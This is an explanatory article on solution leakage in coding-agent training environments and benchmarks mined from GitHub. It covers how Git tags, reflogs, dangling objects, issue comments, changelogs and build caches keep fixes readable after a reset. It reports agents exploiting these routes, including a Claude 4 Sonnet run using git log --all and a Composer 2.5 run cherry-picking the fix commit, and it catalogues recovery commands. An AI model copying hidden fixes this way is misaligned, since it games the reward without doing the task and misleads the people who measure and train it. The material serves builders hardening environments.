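# Repository history and post-fix artifacts in training environments mined from real software projects

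## How repairs in real projects become training tasks

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code until it finishes a task. Developers train such agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt (called a rollout), and training makes the behavior in high-scoring rollouts more likely. This requires many tasks that a program can score without a human judge. Public software projects are a major source because their records contain millions of past repairs, many with tests that check whether the repair works.

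To turn a repair into a task, a builder restores the project to its state just before the repair and asks the agent to make the repair. The agent's copy of the project often still contains the original repair, either in the version-control history or in text written afterwards. An agent that finds it can copy it and earn the full reward without solving the problem.

### From pull request to task

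Most of these projects are on GitHub, which hosts repositories. A repository is a project's files and the record of their earlier states, and each recorded state is a commit. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature writes an issue. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, which proposes one or more commits, and the maintainers merge it if they accept it.

To build the tasks in *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. (A test is a small program that runs part of the project and reports a pass or a fail.) They then ran each pull request's tests without the rest of its changes and again with them, and kept only those on which at least one test went from fail to pass. They also dropped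 candidates that would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

Later builders automated the procedure. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 20 programming languages, and one entry in its collection shows how each part of a pull request is used. In June 2021 Elastic Synthetics, a tool for running scripted browser checks, had an open issue about errors in the code that runs before and after the checks. The tool caught these errors but did not attach them properly to its reports. A developer submitted a pull request whose description included "fix #280", where 280 was the issue's number. Mining programs use such mentions to link pull requests to issues.

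The issue's text became the task text. The program then split the pull request's changes by file name, counting any file with "test" or "e2e" in its name as a test file. The changes to other files, here only `runner.ts`, became the gold patch, a list of lines to add and remove that serves as the reference solution. The changes to test files supplied the hidden tests, which decide the reward. One of them, "run journey - failed on beforeAll", fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The agent starts from the base commit, the state of the project before the pull request. The fix commit is the later commit that added the repair to the project.

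A task also needs a working computer environment with the right version of every library, or the tests will fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Builders package it as a Docker image, a file from which a machine can start an identical sandbox any number of times. This used to be slow manual work. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, spent about 200 hours of human labor and 10,000 hours of processor time on 2,438 tasks. For SWE-rebench V2, an agent works out the installation once per repository, and the builders reuse it for every task from that repository. They run the complete test suite before and after the fix, repeat this three times, and drop any task whose results vary. They also keep a task only if three language models all rate its issue as clear enough to act on. These checks left 32,079 tasks out of about 580,000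 candidates.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built the tasks in *R2E-Gym* directly from commits, most of which have no issue attached. A language model wrote the task text using the tests that fail before the change and pass after it, and the builders generated tests where a commit had none. This approach yields more tasks, and they found no real loss in training value. Models trained on 400 trajectories solved 27.8% of benchmark tasks when the training tasks had synthetic text and 28.0% when they had real issues. (A trajectory is the full record of a rollout, with the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output.) But task text written this way can give away the solution. It is a post-fix artifact, meaning text or a file that the agent can read and that a person or model wrote after the fix or with knowledge of it.

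### What the reward measures

The hidden tests fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail at the base commit and pass after the fix, so they check the repair. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that the agent hasn't broken anything. Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more. A median of 51 further tests per task check existing behavior.

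Write B for the base commit, p for the agent's patch, F for the fail-to-pass tests and P for the pass-to-pass tests. The usual reward is then:

R(p) = 1 if every test in F and P passes on B with p applied, and R(p) = 0 otherwise.

This formula computes the reward from the final patch alone, so the trajectory has no effect on it. Suppose one rollout reads the code, reproduces the bug and works out a repair, while another prints the fix commit and copies its contents. If both end with the same patch, they earn the same reward, and training reinforces both. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained on such tasks, states that a published fix can pass the tests without showing that the agent derived the repair from the bug report and the code.

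The gold patch is the safest answer available to an agent. A builder admits a task only after seeing the gold patch pass, so its reward is known in advance, unlike that of any patch the agent writes itself. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 17,861 tasks that had already passed the usual before-and-after check. On 1,233 of them, the tests required behavior not described in the issue. An agent working from such an issue can write a reasonable repair and earn nothing, while an agent that copies the developers' repair passes. The audit also found 5,351 tasks, about 30%, on which a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward.

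Copying a fix differs from tampering with the tests, although people often call both reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the task intends). *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, separates the two. In verifier exploitation, the agent changes or bypasses the tests so that an incorrect solution receives a reward. In solution leakage, it recovers the project's own fix from later history or from an outside copy of the repository. Stronger tests don't help with leakage, because the code is correct and the tests are already sound, but passing them doesn't show that the agent can repair similar bugs.

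### Collections for training and for testing

The same issue, repository and hidden tests can serve as a benchmark task or a training environment. A benchmark scores a model by the share of tasks it solves, while training uses the pass or fail result on each task to adjust the model. A fault in how builders prepare the repository therefore inflates benchmark scores and rewards bad habits during training.

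The SWE-bench benchmark came with a separate training set of 19,000 issues and pull requests from 37 other projects, but these had no runnable environments, so a model could only imitate the patches. Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym to provide training tasks with runnable environments. They applied SWE-bench's own extraction and validation scripts to a different set of projects so that training and test tasks would not overlap. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) used one pipeline to produce 21,336 tasks suitable for training and, from the same collection, a benchmark of 294 tasks.

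| Collection | Year | Tasks | Projects | Mined from | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 | 12 | pull requests | benchmark |
| SWE-Gym | 2024 | 2,438 | 11 | pull requests | training |
| R2E-Gym | 2025 | 8,135 (4,578 without SWE-bench projects) | 10 in the smaller set | commits | training |
| SWE-rebench | 2025 | 21,336 | 3,468 | pull requests | training and benchmark |
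| SWE-rebench V2 | 2026 | 32,079, plus over 120,000 without ready-made images | 3,617 for the main set | pull requests | training |

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is old for the field. The best model at the time solved 1.96% of its tasks. Researchers still report results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked, but OpenAI has stopped doing so. It cited contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions may have appeared in models' training data.

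The training collections have stayed in use longer. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues trained on R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. *FC-SWE* (2026), from the same month, used 4,518 R2E-Gym tasks, and *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), from November, combined SWE-Gym with the smaller R2E-Gym set. Any flaws in the environments of 2024 and 2025 can therefore still affect models being trained now, unless the people reusing the environments fix them first.

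*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger pipeline, with more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages, mined mainly from pull requests and commits. *SWE-Universe* (2026) started from 33.3 million pull requests and produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. At that size, nobody can inspect each repository by hand, so any cleaning has to be automatic.

SWE-smith, another widely used collection, starts from working code instead. Its builders insert new bugs and look for tests that then fail. *ThunderSync* (2026), which uses the collection for training, reports 50,908 Python tasks in the current release. No developer fixed these bugs, so there is no fix commit to find. The answer is the project's code from before the bug was inserted.

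### What Git stores

Nearly all of these projects keep their history in Git, the version-control program around which GitHub is built. A Git repository consists mainly of stored objects and of pointers to them. The Git documentation lists four types of object:

- A blob holds the contents of one file.
- A tree represents a directory. It lists file names and, for each, the blob or further tree that belongs to it.
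- A commit records one state of the whole project. It contains the ID of the top-level tree, the IDs of its parents (the commits that it directly follows), an author, a time and a message.
- A tag object attaches a name and a message to another object, usually a commit that marks a release.

Each Git object's ID is a cryptographic hash of its type and contents. An object never changes after Git creates it, and anyone who has the ID can retrieve the exact contents for as long as the object exists. A commit stores a complete snapshot rather than a list of changes, so `git show` works out the changes by comparing the commit's snapshot with its parent's. Running this command on the fix commit usually prints both the gold patch and the hidden tests.

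Because hashes are hard to remember, Git also keeps references, which are named pointers to commits. A branch is a reference that moves forward with each new commit. A tag normally stays fixed and points either directly to a commit or to a tag object. A remote-tracking branch, such as `origin/main`, records which commit a branch pointed to in another copy of the repository, typically the one on GitHub, when the local copy last connected to it. `HEAD` marks the branch or commit the user is working on. Git also keeps a reflog for each branch and for `HEAD`, a local list of the commits that pointer has referred to in the past.

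Here is a project with four commits. Time runs from left to right, each arrow points from a commit to its parent, and the names underneath are references.

```
A  <---  B  <---  F  <---  L
         |                 |
        main          origin/main
                       tag v2.0
```

B is the base commit, F is the fix commit, and L is a later commit. The builder has just moved `main` from L back to B, so the files on disk look as they did before the fix. Commits link only to earlier commits, so no chain of links leads from B to F. But `origin/main` and the tag still lead to L, and L leads to F. In Git, an object is reachable if a chain of links from any reference leads to it, so F is still reachable.

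If the builder then deletes `origin/main` and the tag, no reference leads to F or L, but both remain in storage because **moving or deleting a reference doesn't delete any stored objects**. L is now a dangling commit, meaning that no reference or other commit points to it. F is also unreachable, but it isn't dangling because L points to it as a parent. The command `git fsck` can list dangling commits, and anyone who finds L this way can follow its parent link to F.

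The command `git gc` performs garbage collection, which includes pruning, the removal of unreachable objects. According to the Git manual, its default settings delay deletion for a long time. Git treats anything a reflog lists as still in use, and here the reflog of `main` lists L, where the branch stood before the builder moved it. By default, such an entry lasts 30 days if the branch no longer leads to the commit and 90 days otherwise. After the entry expires, Git prunes unreachable objects only if they are more than two weeks old. Automatic collection starts only when a repository has roughly 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packfiles, which are compressed files that each hold many objects. The option `--prune=now` skips the two-week wait, but Git still keeps anything reachable from a reference or a reflog.

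These delays let programmers recover work after a mistake. They also mean that if someone building a training task goes back in time the obvious way, by resetting the project to the base commit, the answer stays on the disk. The later history consists of the commits, tags and branches that are not ancestors of the base commit, including F and L. A scrub removes this history before the agent starts.

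### Reading history and looking up the fix

A project's history is useful to an agent because it shows when a function changed, and commit messages often explain why. Writing in 2025 about the Docker images for SWE-bench, the research institute Epoch AI thought it sensible to give a model the history a human developer would have, but not history from after the pull request was merged. MiMo-V2.6's builders follow the same rule and keep everything up to and including the base commit. In the drawing, the agent can read A and B but not F and L.

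Looking up the fix means obtaining the repair, or information that encodes it, from a source that postdates the base commit. Searching the repository's version control for the fix is called history mining. The agent can also search the web or the rest of the disk.

The rule is clear about commits, but researchers disagree about how to judge commands. The simplest example is `git log --all`, which lists all commits reachable from any reference, including later ones if there are any. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, a study of how current models behave on hard repair tasks, counts the command as honest work, arguing that programmers ordinarily use it and that later commits in its output are not its direct target. Gui considers it cheating when the agent seeks out later commits to find the fix, and more serious cheating when it recovers objects that no reference points to. *One to More,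 More to One* lists the same command first among the suspicious behaviors found in an audit of early trajectories. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines history mining by its purpose, reconstructing a future fix, but accepts very common commands as evidence of it, including plain `git log`, `git grep` and tag lookups.

Judging by purpose requires reading the agent's reasoning, which may be missing or may not mention the purpose. Judging by command is easy to automate, but it also flags agents that were only checking who last changed a file. Gui also counts reproducing a fix remembered from training data as honest, since the model had that knowledge before the run began. Studies that use different rules can therefore report quite different rates of cheating for the same trajectories, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

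## How the fix stays in the repository after the checkout is moved back

An agent can mine only the history that is on its disk, and that depends on how the builder moved the project back to the base commit. The original SWE-bench images used a short shell script for this, with one version per task. Epoch AI printed the script for django-13371, a task from the web framework Django that its engineer picked at random. Three of the commands concern Git:

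```
git clone -o origin <Django's GitHub address> /testbed
git reset --hard 3a9f192b...
git remote remove origin
```

The other lines open up file permissions and install Django. They don't affect the history.

### What each command leaves behind

`git clone` copies every branch and tag that the project has on GitHub when someone builds the image, and all the commits leading up to them. An image built in 2024 for a bug from 2019 therefore contains five years of later work. For Django, the `.git` directory, where Git keeps its objects and references, took up 291 MB of the 330 MB that the script added to the image. Git also creates one local branch, `main`, at the newest commit, and a remote-tracking branch for each branch on GitHub.

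`git reset --hard` makes the files on disk match the base commit and moves `main` back to it. It leaves all other references where they were. Git also records the branch's old position in the reflog and in a small file called `ORIG_HEAD`, so that a user can undo the move.

`git remote remove origin` deletes the stored GitHub address and the remote-tracking branches. The tags stay, because Git doesn't record which remote a tag came from.

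The four-commit project drawn earlier, with base commit B, fix commit F and newest commit L, shows the effect.

| After this command | `main` | `origin/main` | Tag v2.0 | Reflog of `main` | Commits in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git clone` | L | L | L | L | A, B, F, L |
| `git reset --hard` | B | L | L | L, then B | A, B, F, L |
| `git remote remove` | B | deleted | L | L, then B | A, B, F, L |

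None of the commands deletes a commit, but a quick check with plain `git log` doesn't show F and L. It starts at `HEAD` and follows parent links backward, so it lists only B and A. `git log --all` also lists F and L because the tag leads to them, and `git log v2.0` and `git log ORIG_HEAD` reach them too.

An agent can search a project's later commits instead of reading through them, which matters in a large project that may have thousands. `git log --grep` searches commit messages, and `git log -S` finds commits that add or remove a given string, such as a function name from the issue. Developers often put the issue or pull request number in the commit message. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a benchmark that compares agent programs, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the task descriptions contained such numbers, which agents could use to locate the fix.

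*Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) lists `git log -p`, `git branch -a` and `git show` with a later commit's ID as ordinary commands that can reveal the fix. The `-p` option prints each commit's changes. In a copy with `HEAD` at the base commit, `git log -p` shows later commits only if it is given `--all` or the name of a later branch or tag. An agent can therefore read the earlier history without seeing the fix, but if it adds `--all` out of habit, the output will include the fix.

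### Where later history survives

Other builders prepare their repositories with different commands, and those commands determine what remains of the fix. The places below are ordered from those that everyday commands display to those that take some knowledge of Git's storage to find.

**Local branches.** A builder can also move back with `git checkout` and the ID of the base commit. The files end up the same as after a reset, but `checkout` moves only `HEAD` and leaves `main` at the newest commit. Liu and colleagues describe training images in this state, with `main` typically thousands of commits ahead of `HEAD`. In *Avalon-M1*, a report on training teams of agents, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in 519 of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks (about a fifth), where the finished implementation was still on the `main` branch. Removing the remote or cutting off the network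 doesn't help, because the branch and its commits are on the local disk. A hard reset moves only the branch in use, so any other local branch stays where it was.

Removing the remote also leaves tags in place. Large projects tag every release, and the history of any release made after the fix normally includes the fix, so a single leftover tag can expose the answer. Builders may still need to keep some tags. Pytest, a Python testing tool, works out its own version number from the nearest earlier tag during installation, so deleting all tags beforehand can break the installation. Only tags at or before the base commit are needed for this.

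A cleaning script can also miss tags because of where Git stores them. After a clone, Git usually keeps tags together in one file, `packed-refs`, instead of in separate files under `.git/refs/tags`. A script that deletes only the separate files can finish without an error and remove nothing. Liu and colleagues delete references with a Git command that covers both forms.

Remote-tracking branches survive when a builder resets the project but doesn't remove the remote. The builder may leave it because the sandbox has no network access, but `origin/main` is stored locally, so Git can read everything reachable from it offline. Plain `git branch` doesn't list remote-tracking branches, so a quick check can miss them. GitHub also publishes a reference for each pull request. An ordinary clone ignores these, but `git clone --mirror` copies them, including the one for the pull request that contains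 the fix. Deleting branches and tags doesn't remove these references.

**Reflogs and saved pointers.** The reflog in a freshly prepared copy is short, often with one entry for the clone and one for the reset. The clone entry gives the ID of the newest commit, and parent links lead from there to the fix. Programmers routinely recover work this way. *Multiple consecutive resets*, a test for language models from the Git software maker GitKraken, creates four commits, resets the project by two, and asks the model to find one of the lost commits with `git reflog`.

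Deleting all later branches and tags and then running `git gc --prune=now` is a common mistake, because the reflog still refers to the later history and Git keeps all of it. Unlike the reflog, `ORIG_HEAD` doesn't stop Git from pruning a commit, but the file reveals the commit's ID while the commit exists. A builder who checks with `git log --all` won't notice this, because that command ignores `ORIG_HEAD`. `FETCH_HEAD`, which Git writes when a user downloads commits with `git fetch`, can reveal an ID in the same way.

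**Dangling commits.** If the builder also clears the reflogs but doesn't prune, L remains as a dangling commit that `git fsck` can list. By default, `git fsck` counts everything in a reflog as reachable, so on a copy with intact reflogs it doesn't report L unless it is run with `--no-reflogs`. An empty list from plain `git fsck` can therefore mean either that the later history is gone or that a reflog still refers to it.

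Removing the remote can also create dangling commits. Most projects have side branches on GitHub, such as those for maintaining old releases. Once Git deletes the remote-tracking branches, the newest commits on those side branches may have no reference. They remain in storage, and some of them have the fix among their ancestors.

A clone usually arrives as one large packfile, so `git prune` has almost nothing to delete on a fresh clone. The command deletes unreachable objects only if Git stores them as separate files; according to the Git manual, packed ones remain. `git gc` does rewrite the packs, but by default it sets recent unreachable objects aside instead of deleting them. Until a builder repacks the repository without the unreachable objects, an agent can list every stored object, reachable or not, with `git cat-file --batch-all-objects --batch-check` and then open the commits one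 by one.

The fix can also remain readable through another clone's storage. Builders who make many tasks from one project may have the clones share objects to avoid copying the full history for each task. `git clone --shared` and `git clone --reference` write the location of the other clone's storage into a file called `alternates`, and Git then reads from both places. Even if a builder deletes the references in the task's copy, clears its reflogs and prunes it, Git can still open the fix commit by its ID, because pruning one repository doesn't delete objects from another. With `--alternate-refs`, `git log` also starts from the other clone's branches and tags. A linked worktree, which is a second working directory for the same repository, shares branches and tags as well as objects.

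Epoch AI saved space by a different method, which also complicates cleaning. A Docker image consists of layers, and images can share the lower ones. All 850 Django tasks rely on 12 shared environment images, so Epoch AI moved the clone into those and left only the reset to be done for each task. For django-13371, this cut the task's own layer from 330 MB to 40 MB. But a shared clone has to contain the base commits of all the tasks built on it, so it also contains history that came after the base commits of the oldest tasks. A builder can remove that history only afterward, task by task, and each removal would write a new packfile and use up much of the saved space.

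### The discovery in 2025

In a side note to that post, in July 2025, the engineer named two ways to get around the reset and the removal of the remote. A model could check out a later version tag or find dangling commits, perhaps with `git fsck --lost-found`. The engineer thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but might be with future ones. Epoch AI still published its images with the later history inside because it wanted them to be identical to those from the original scripts.

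In September 2025, Jacob Kahn of Meta reported that agents were already finding fixes in the repository history. The report is issue 465 in the SWE-bench repository, "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation", which Liu and colleagues credit to Kahn and four co-authors. In one example, an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet attempted pytest-6202, a task from a 2019 issue. The image contained tags that led to commits as late as September 2024. The agent ran `git log --all` and found the fix. It then wrote that the bug was real, that later versions of pytest had fixed it, and that version 5.2.4 needed the same fix. Anthropic had released Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, so a model capable of this was already in use when the engineer wrote the warning.

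Deleting the tags would have stopped that command but left the fix accessible. The setup script had cloned pytest at its newest commit and then reset it, so the reflog and `ORIG_HEAD` both recorded the newest commit's ID, and the packfile still contained all the objects. An agent could have run `git reflog`, copied the ID and read back through the history to the fix. A proper repair had to remove the references and the reflog entries and then prune the objects.

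A member of the SWE-bench team publicly called this a classic bug and said the team had wrongly believed its code was sufficient to hide later history. In the script that Epoch AI printed, only the line that removes the remote fits this description. Other team members said that they had read many trajectories without noticing the problem, and that only recent models seemed to exploit it, perhaps because training had taught them to. They also said that it affected a tiny fraction of runs, but the evidence for this was thin because the team had done only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old trajectories.

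The team's patch, pull request 471, strips later history from the environment images. Jain writes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post for the coding-tool company Cursor, that more cleaning followed in early 2026 with pull request 533. But a patch to the build code doesn't change images people have already downloaded. Cursor's stored images predated the patch, and Jain describes a run in which an agent using Cursor's model Composer 2.5 found the fix commit in the bundled history, printed its changes with `git show`, and applied them with `git cherry-pick`, which copies a commit's changes onto the current branch.

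As long as old images stay in use, two laboratories can both report a score on SWE-bench Verified when only one of them gives its agents the fixes. Readers can't tell from the benchmark's name alone whether a laboratory's agents had the fixes.

### Which collections shipped later history

The same fault turned up in other benchmarks and training collections, most of which reused SWE-bench's methods. One is SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), traces the leak to the benchmark's original setup, which gives the agent the full history and performs only a hard reset. The table gives the latest status that published accounts support.

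| Collection | What agents could find | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | the full later history, through tags and reflogs | cleaned at the source; Liu and colleagues describe it as clean in October 2026 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | the full later history, including the fixes | Zheng and colleagues clean their own copies; no confirmed repair at the source |
| SWE-bench Pro | later commits, through branches, tags or reflogs | still uncleaned in October 2026, according to Liu and colleagues; CAIS offers a patched copy |
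| SWE-Gym and OpenSWE | the full later history | Zarov and colleagues rebuilt their own copies |
| MiMo coding tasks | the implementation, on `main`, in 519 tasks | Zarov and colleagues rebuilt their own copies |
| R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE | the full later history in most of them | Liu and colleagues prune each container before use |
| SWE-smith | the working code, in the current commit | Zarov and colleagues rebuilt their own copies |

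Zheng and colleagues found that the image-building code for SWE-bench Multilingual removed later history only for Python projects. For all others, it removed the remote but left the local history intact. This left all 300 Multilingual tasks unprotected, because they are in languages such as Java, Go, Rust and PHP. The Python tasks in Claw-SWE-Bench come from a different collection. Zheng and colleagues noticed the problem only when they inspected the containers by hand. After they removed the later history, none of the eight models they tested scored higher than before, and some scored several points lower. It isn't clear whether pull request 533 extended the cleaning to other languages, so it is worth inspecting the images before using them.

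Nobody appears to have repaired the official SWE-bench Pro images. Liu and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the images still contained the fix commit, and contrasted them with the clean ones for Verified. Gupta and colleagues also found later objects in the public containers and made their own cleaned versions for comparison. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page lists updates up to early February 2026, including removing outdated tests and repairing tasks that took too long to score, but it doesn't mention cleaning the history. The list is weak evidence because it predates Liu and colleagues' statement and a maintainer can replace an image without announcing it. Scale AI may also have changed the images since October.

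CAIS published a repaired version and sent its changes to Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, but warns that Harbor's official SWE-bench Pro images may remain unpatched. Two teams that run the benchmark through Harbor can therefore be using different environments. The CAIS version keeps the original history on the agent's disk. It moves the `.git` directory to a hidden location, gives the agent a new repository with a single commit, and restores the original for scoring. This stops ordinary Git commands from finding the fix, but an agent that searches the whole disk might still find the old directory. CAIS says its changes may not be comprehensive.

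The training collections have had less public scrutiny than the benchmarks. SWE-Gym may have inherited the fault from the SWE-bench scripts that its builders reused. Zarov and colleagues found that `git log --all` exposed the upstream fix in both SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, another open collection. They rebuilt the repositories so that nothing after the base commit was reachable through commits, references or reflogs. That fixed the environments in their training run, but anyone else who downloads the collections may still get the original images.

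Liu and colleagues drew their tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, and report that most of their training corpora came as unpruned clones. They don't say which one, if any, was clean. Anyone who trains on these datasets or interprets earlier results from them therefore has to check each one. Knowing only that agents were trained on R2E-Gym, for example, doesn't establish whether they could look up the fixes.

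Zarov and colleagues found a related fault in SWE-smith, whose builders insert the bugs themselves. Each bug was applied as an uncommitted change, so the working code was still in the current commit. `git diff` showed the bug, and `git checkout --` followed by the file's name restored the original. Deleting later commits would not have removed the working code, because it was in the base commit itself.

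## Text and files written after the fix

Cleaning a repository's Git history doesn't remove all the text that people wrote during or after the fix. Some of it remains in the task description, which the agent reads before running any commands, and some in ordinary files in the sandbox.

A task in SWE-rebench V2 shows how much such texts can differ in what they reveal about the fix. Crawler-commons, a Java library for web crawlers, reads sitemaps, the files in which websites list their pages. A contributor opened an issue asking for the parser to stop reading a web address at the closing `</loc>` tag. The developer who fixed this explained in the pull request that, at the start of each `<loc>`, the parser should close any `<sitemap>` element still open and keep that sitemap if the previous `<loc>` contained a valid address. The fix also added a changelog line that does little more than repeat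 the issue's title and number. An agent that starts from the issue has to work out the method, but it would only have to write the code if the builder used the pull request's description as the task text.

### Issue descriptions and comments

People often keep writing in an issue after the project has solved it. A maintainer may explain the fix in a comment, or the user who opened the issue may edit the description to add the answer. A builder who downloads the issue years later can copy this text into the task.

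For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues kept only comments from before the pull request's first commit. This cut-off is easy to apply because GitHub records when each comment was created. But because it relies on creation times, it keeps any text that someone later added to an old comment or description. SWE-rebench V2 takes its issues from GitHub Archive, a public log of GitHub activity. Such a log may preserve the original wording, which a builder could use instead of the current text.

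A cut-off can also fail when the repair is older than the pull request behind the task. The developers of aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, fixed a bug in pull request 9032, then copied the fix to the version 3.11 branch in pull request 9047. SWE-rebench V2 includes a task made from the copy. If a builder sets the cut-off by pull request 9047, comments written between the original fix and the copy still fall before it. The title of pull request 9047 also gives the number of the original pull request and the shortened ID of its commit.

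Dropping later comments can also remove details the agent needs. Developers often settle details such as the name of a new option while they discuss a fix. Without that discussion, the agent has to guess, and the hidden tests may reject a reasonable guess.

The best-known count of solutions in issues comes from *SWE-Bench+* (2024). Three of its authors manually reviewed 251 patches that GPT-4 had written using SWE-agent, an early agent program, and that had passed the hidden tests. For 82 of the patches (32.67%), they found the solution in the issue or its comments. The share was about the same in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset (18 of 54 passing patches), and in SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112). Although GPT-4 is long out of date, the Verified count still matters because the human review behind that subset evidently didn't remove issues that contain the solution.

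The 32.67% is best read as an upper limit on how often a successful run had the solution in its prompt. It doesn't show that GPT-4 copied a third of its solutions. The count combines solutions found in descriptions and comments, and it isn't clear that the model saw the comments. *SWE-Bench+* states that models received them through a field called `hints_text`. But Jimenez and colleagues say that their own experiments didn't use that field, and their appendix is inconsistent about whether the main task text also includes early comments. SWE-agent's runs were separate from those experiments, so what the model saw depends on what SWE-agent put in its prompt. If it left the comments out, some of the 82 solutions never reached the model.

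Counting only the descriptions gives a lower figure, though for a different group of tasks. *Agentless* (2024), a paper on a simpler repair method, classified the issues in SWE-bench Lite whether or not a model had solved them. In 4.3% of them the description contained the developers' exact patch, and in a further 9.7% it gave the complete steps for the fix. Another 5.0% proposed a solution that differed from the developers' own, which can mislead an agent that follows it.

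The 2024 count also covered only patches that passed. Without the same count for failed attempts, nobody can tell how much the solutions helped. Many of these solutions may also have been written before the fix. A user who has found the faulty line will often say so in the issue, where the developer who made the fix could also read it. An agent that follows such advice isn't looking up the fix, but the task is still poor training material because the agent can earn the reward by copying from its prompt.

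### Pull-request numbers and descriptions

A task's ID usually includes the number of the pull request that fixed the bug. SWE-bench builds each ID from the repository's name and this number. SWE-rebench V2 also puts the number in the name of the Docker image, as in `elastic-synthetics:316-f52f0bf`, where `f52f0bf` is the shortened ID of the base commit.

An agent can use the number to find the repair, although the number itself contains no information about it. The agent can look it up on GitHub, where it leads to the page with the complete change, or search for it in commit messages if the repository's later history is intact. The builder can easily prevent this by keeping the real ID outside the sandbox and using a random one in folder names, prompts and anything else the agent can read.

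Pull-request descriptions are harder to leave out, because most pull requests have no linked issue to use instead. While building SWE-rebench V2, Badertdinov and colleagues found 8.6 million pull requests with tests, but only about 800,000 of them had a linked issue. They released a second collection of over 120,000 tasks based on pull requests without a linked issue.

A raw pull request description can reveal where to find the fix as well as how it works. In a pull request for WTForms, a Python library for web forms, the developer wrote that the changes were in commit 44a1cec. If the repository still stores that commit, an agent can print it with one command. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore had a language model write new task descriptions from the original description and the gold patch. They instructed it not to mention file names, function names, commit IDs or code, and not to describe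 algorithms.

The same instructions call for a short section on the bug's root cause. Finding the cause is often the hardest part of a repair, so a text that follows every rule can still leave the agent with much less to work out.

To measure how much these texts leaked, the team generated them for 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro. A language model then checked each text for implementation details that were missing from the benchmark's own task description. It found some in 117 texts (23.0%), and 12 of those (2.4% of the total) contained the explicit solution. At that rate, a collection of 120,000 tasks would include about 2,800 whose texts contained the solution, although the team also filters out suspicious texts.

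The 23.0% probably understates how much more these texts reveal than an ordinary issue would. SWE-bench Pro's descriptions already include detailed requirements and interfaces, which its builders added so that correct solutions wouldn't fail the tests for using a different name. The judge counted only information beyond what those descriptions include. Badertdinov and colleagues describe the larger collection as lower-confidence and supply labels for filtering it.

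Rewriting makes far more tasks available, and R2E-Gym's results suggest that synthetic text can train a model as well as real issues do. But it requires at least one model call per task, plus a check for leaks. The rewrite can also omit a detail that the hidden tests depend on.

### Changelogs and documentation

Many projects require developers to update the changelog in the same pull request as the fix. The entry is then part of the gold patch, so moving the project back to the base commit removes it along with the new code. In the crawler-commons task, the file `CHANGES.txt` at the base commit already lists other changes for the coming version 0.11, but not this one. Whether an agent can read the missing line depends on what else is available:

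| State of the repository | Can the agent read the new line? |
|---|---|
| Files at the base commit | No |
| A later branch or tag remains | Yes, with `git show`, the name of the branch or tag, and `:CHANGES.txt` |
| References deleted, later commits still stored | Yes, once the agent has found a later commit's ID |
| Later history pruned, GitHub accessible | Yes, on the project's GitHub page |
| Later history pruned, no network | No, unless a later copy of the project is on the disk |

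This particular line contains no more information than the issue, so it would mainly help the agent by showing which version contains the fix. The agent could then read the code in that version. Changelogs suit this kind of search because they are short, sorted by version and full of issue numbers. Some projects write a separate small file for each change and combine the files at release. The aiohttp fix, for example, added `CHANGES/9032.bugfix.rst`. In such a project, a list of file names is enough to show that a fix exists.

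Release notes for a new feature usually name its options and their default values. A migration guide shows users how to change their code for a new version, so it gives the new function names and arguments, which the hidden tests often check.

Many projects also publish their documentation from a separate branch, often called `gh-pages`, that holds built web pages for the newest version. This branch usually shares no commits with the code branches, so a builder who checks only that the fix commit is gone can leave documentation for the fixed version in the repository.

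For tasks made by resetting a repository to an earlier commit, the remedy is to remove the later history, including any branches that contain it. Deleting documentation that already existed at the base commit has no benefit, and it removes information the original developer had. It can also break the installation, because some packages read their README or changelog while installing.

### Tasks built backwards

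Builders can also start from a project's current code, as in SWE-smith, and plant a bug or remove a feature for the agent to restore. They then don't have to reconstruct old software environments, and they already know that the original code passes the tests. But when they remove a feature, the project's documentation still describes it, comments refer to it, and other functions call it.

An agent can also recover the answer from Git. Zarov and colleagues found that the planted bug in SWE-smith was an uncommitted change, which Git could display and undo. Committing the bug doesn't solve the problem, because the working code is then in the parent commit and `git show` prints the difference. The builder has to create a new repository whose first commit already contains the bug, which closes the leak but leaves the agent without the earlier history.

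Copies of the missing code may also survive outside Git. Installing a Python project can leave its source in a folder called `build/lib`, in a package archive known as a wheel, or in the cache of a package manager such as Conda. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models on several kinds of task at once. In one set, called CodeWorld, the agent implements a whole feature from a requirements document, and the models learned to find the original implementation in these places and copy it back.

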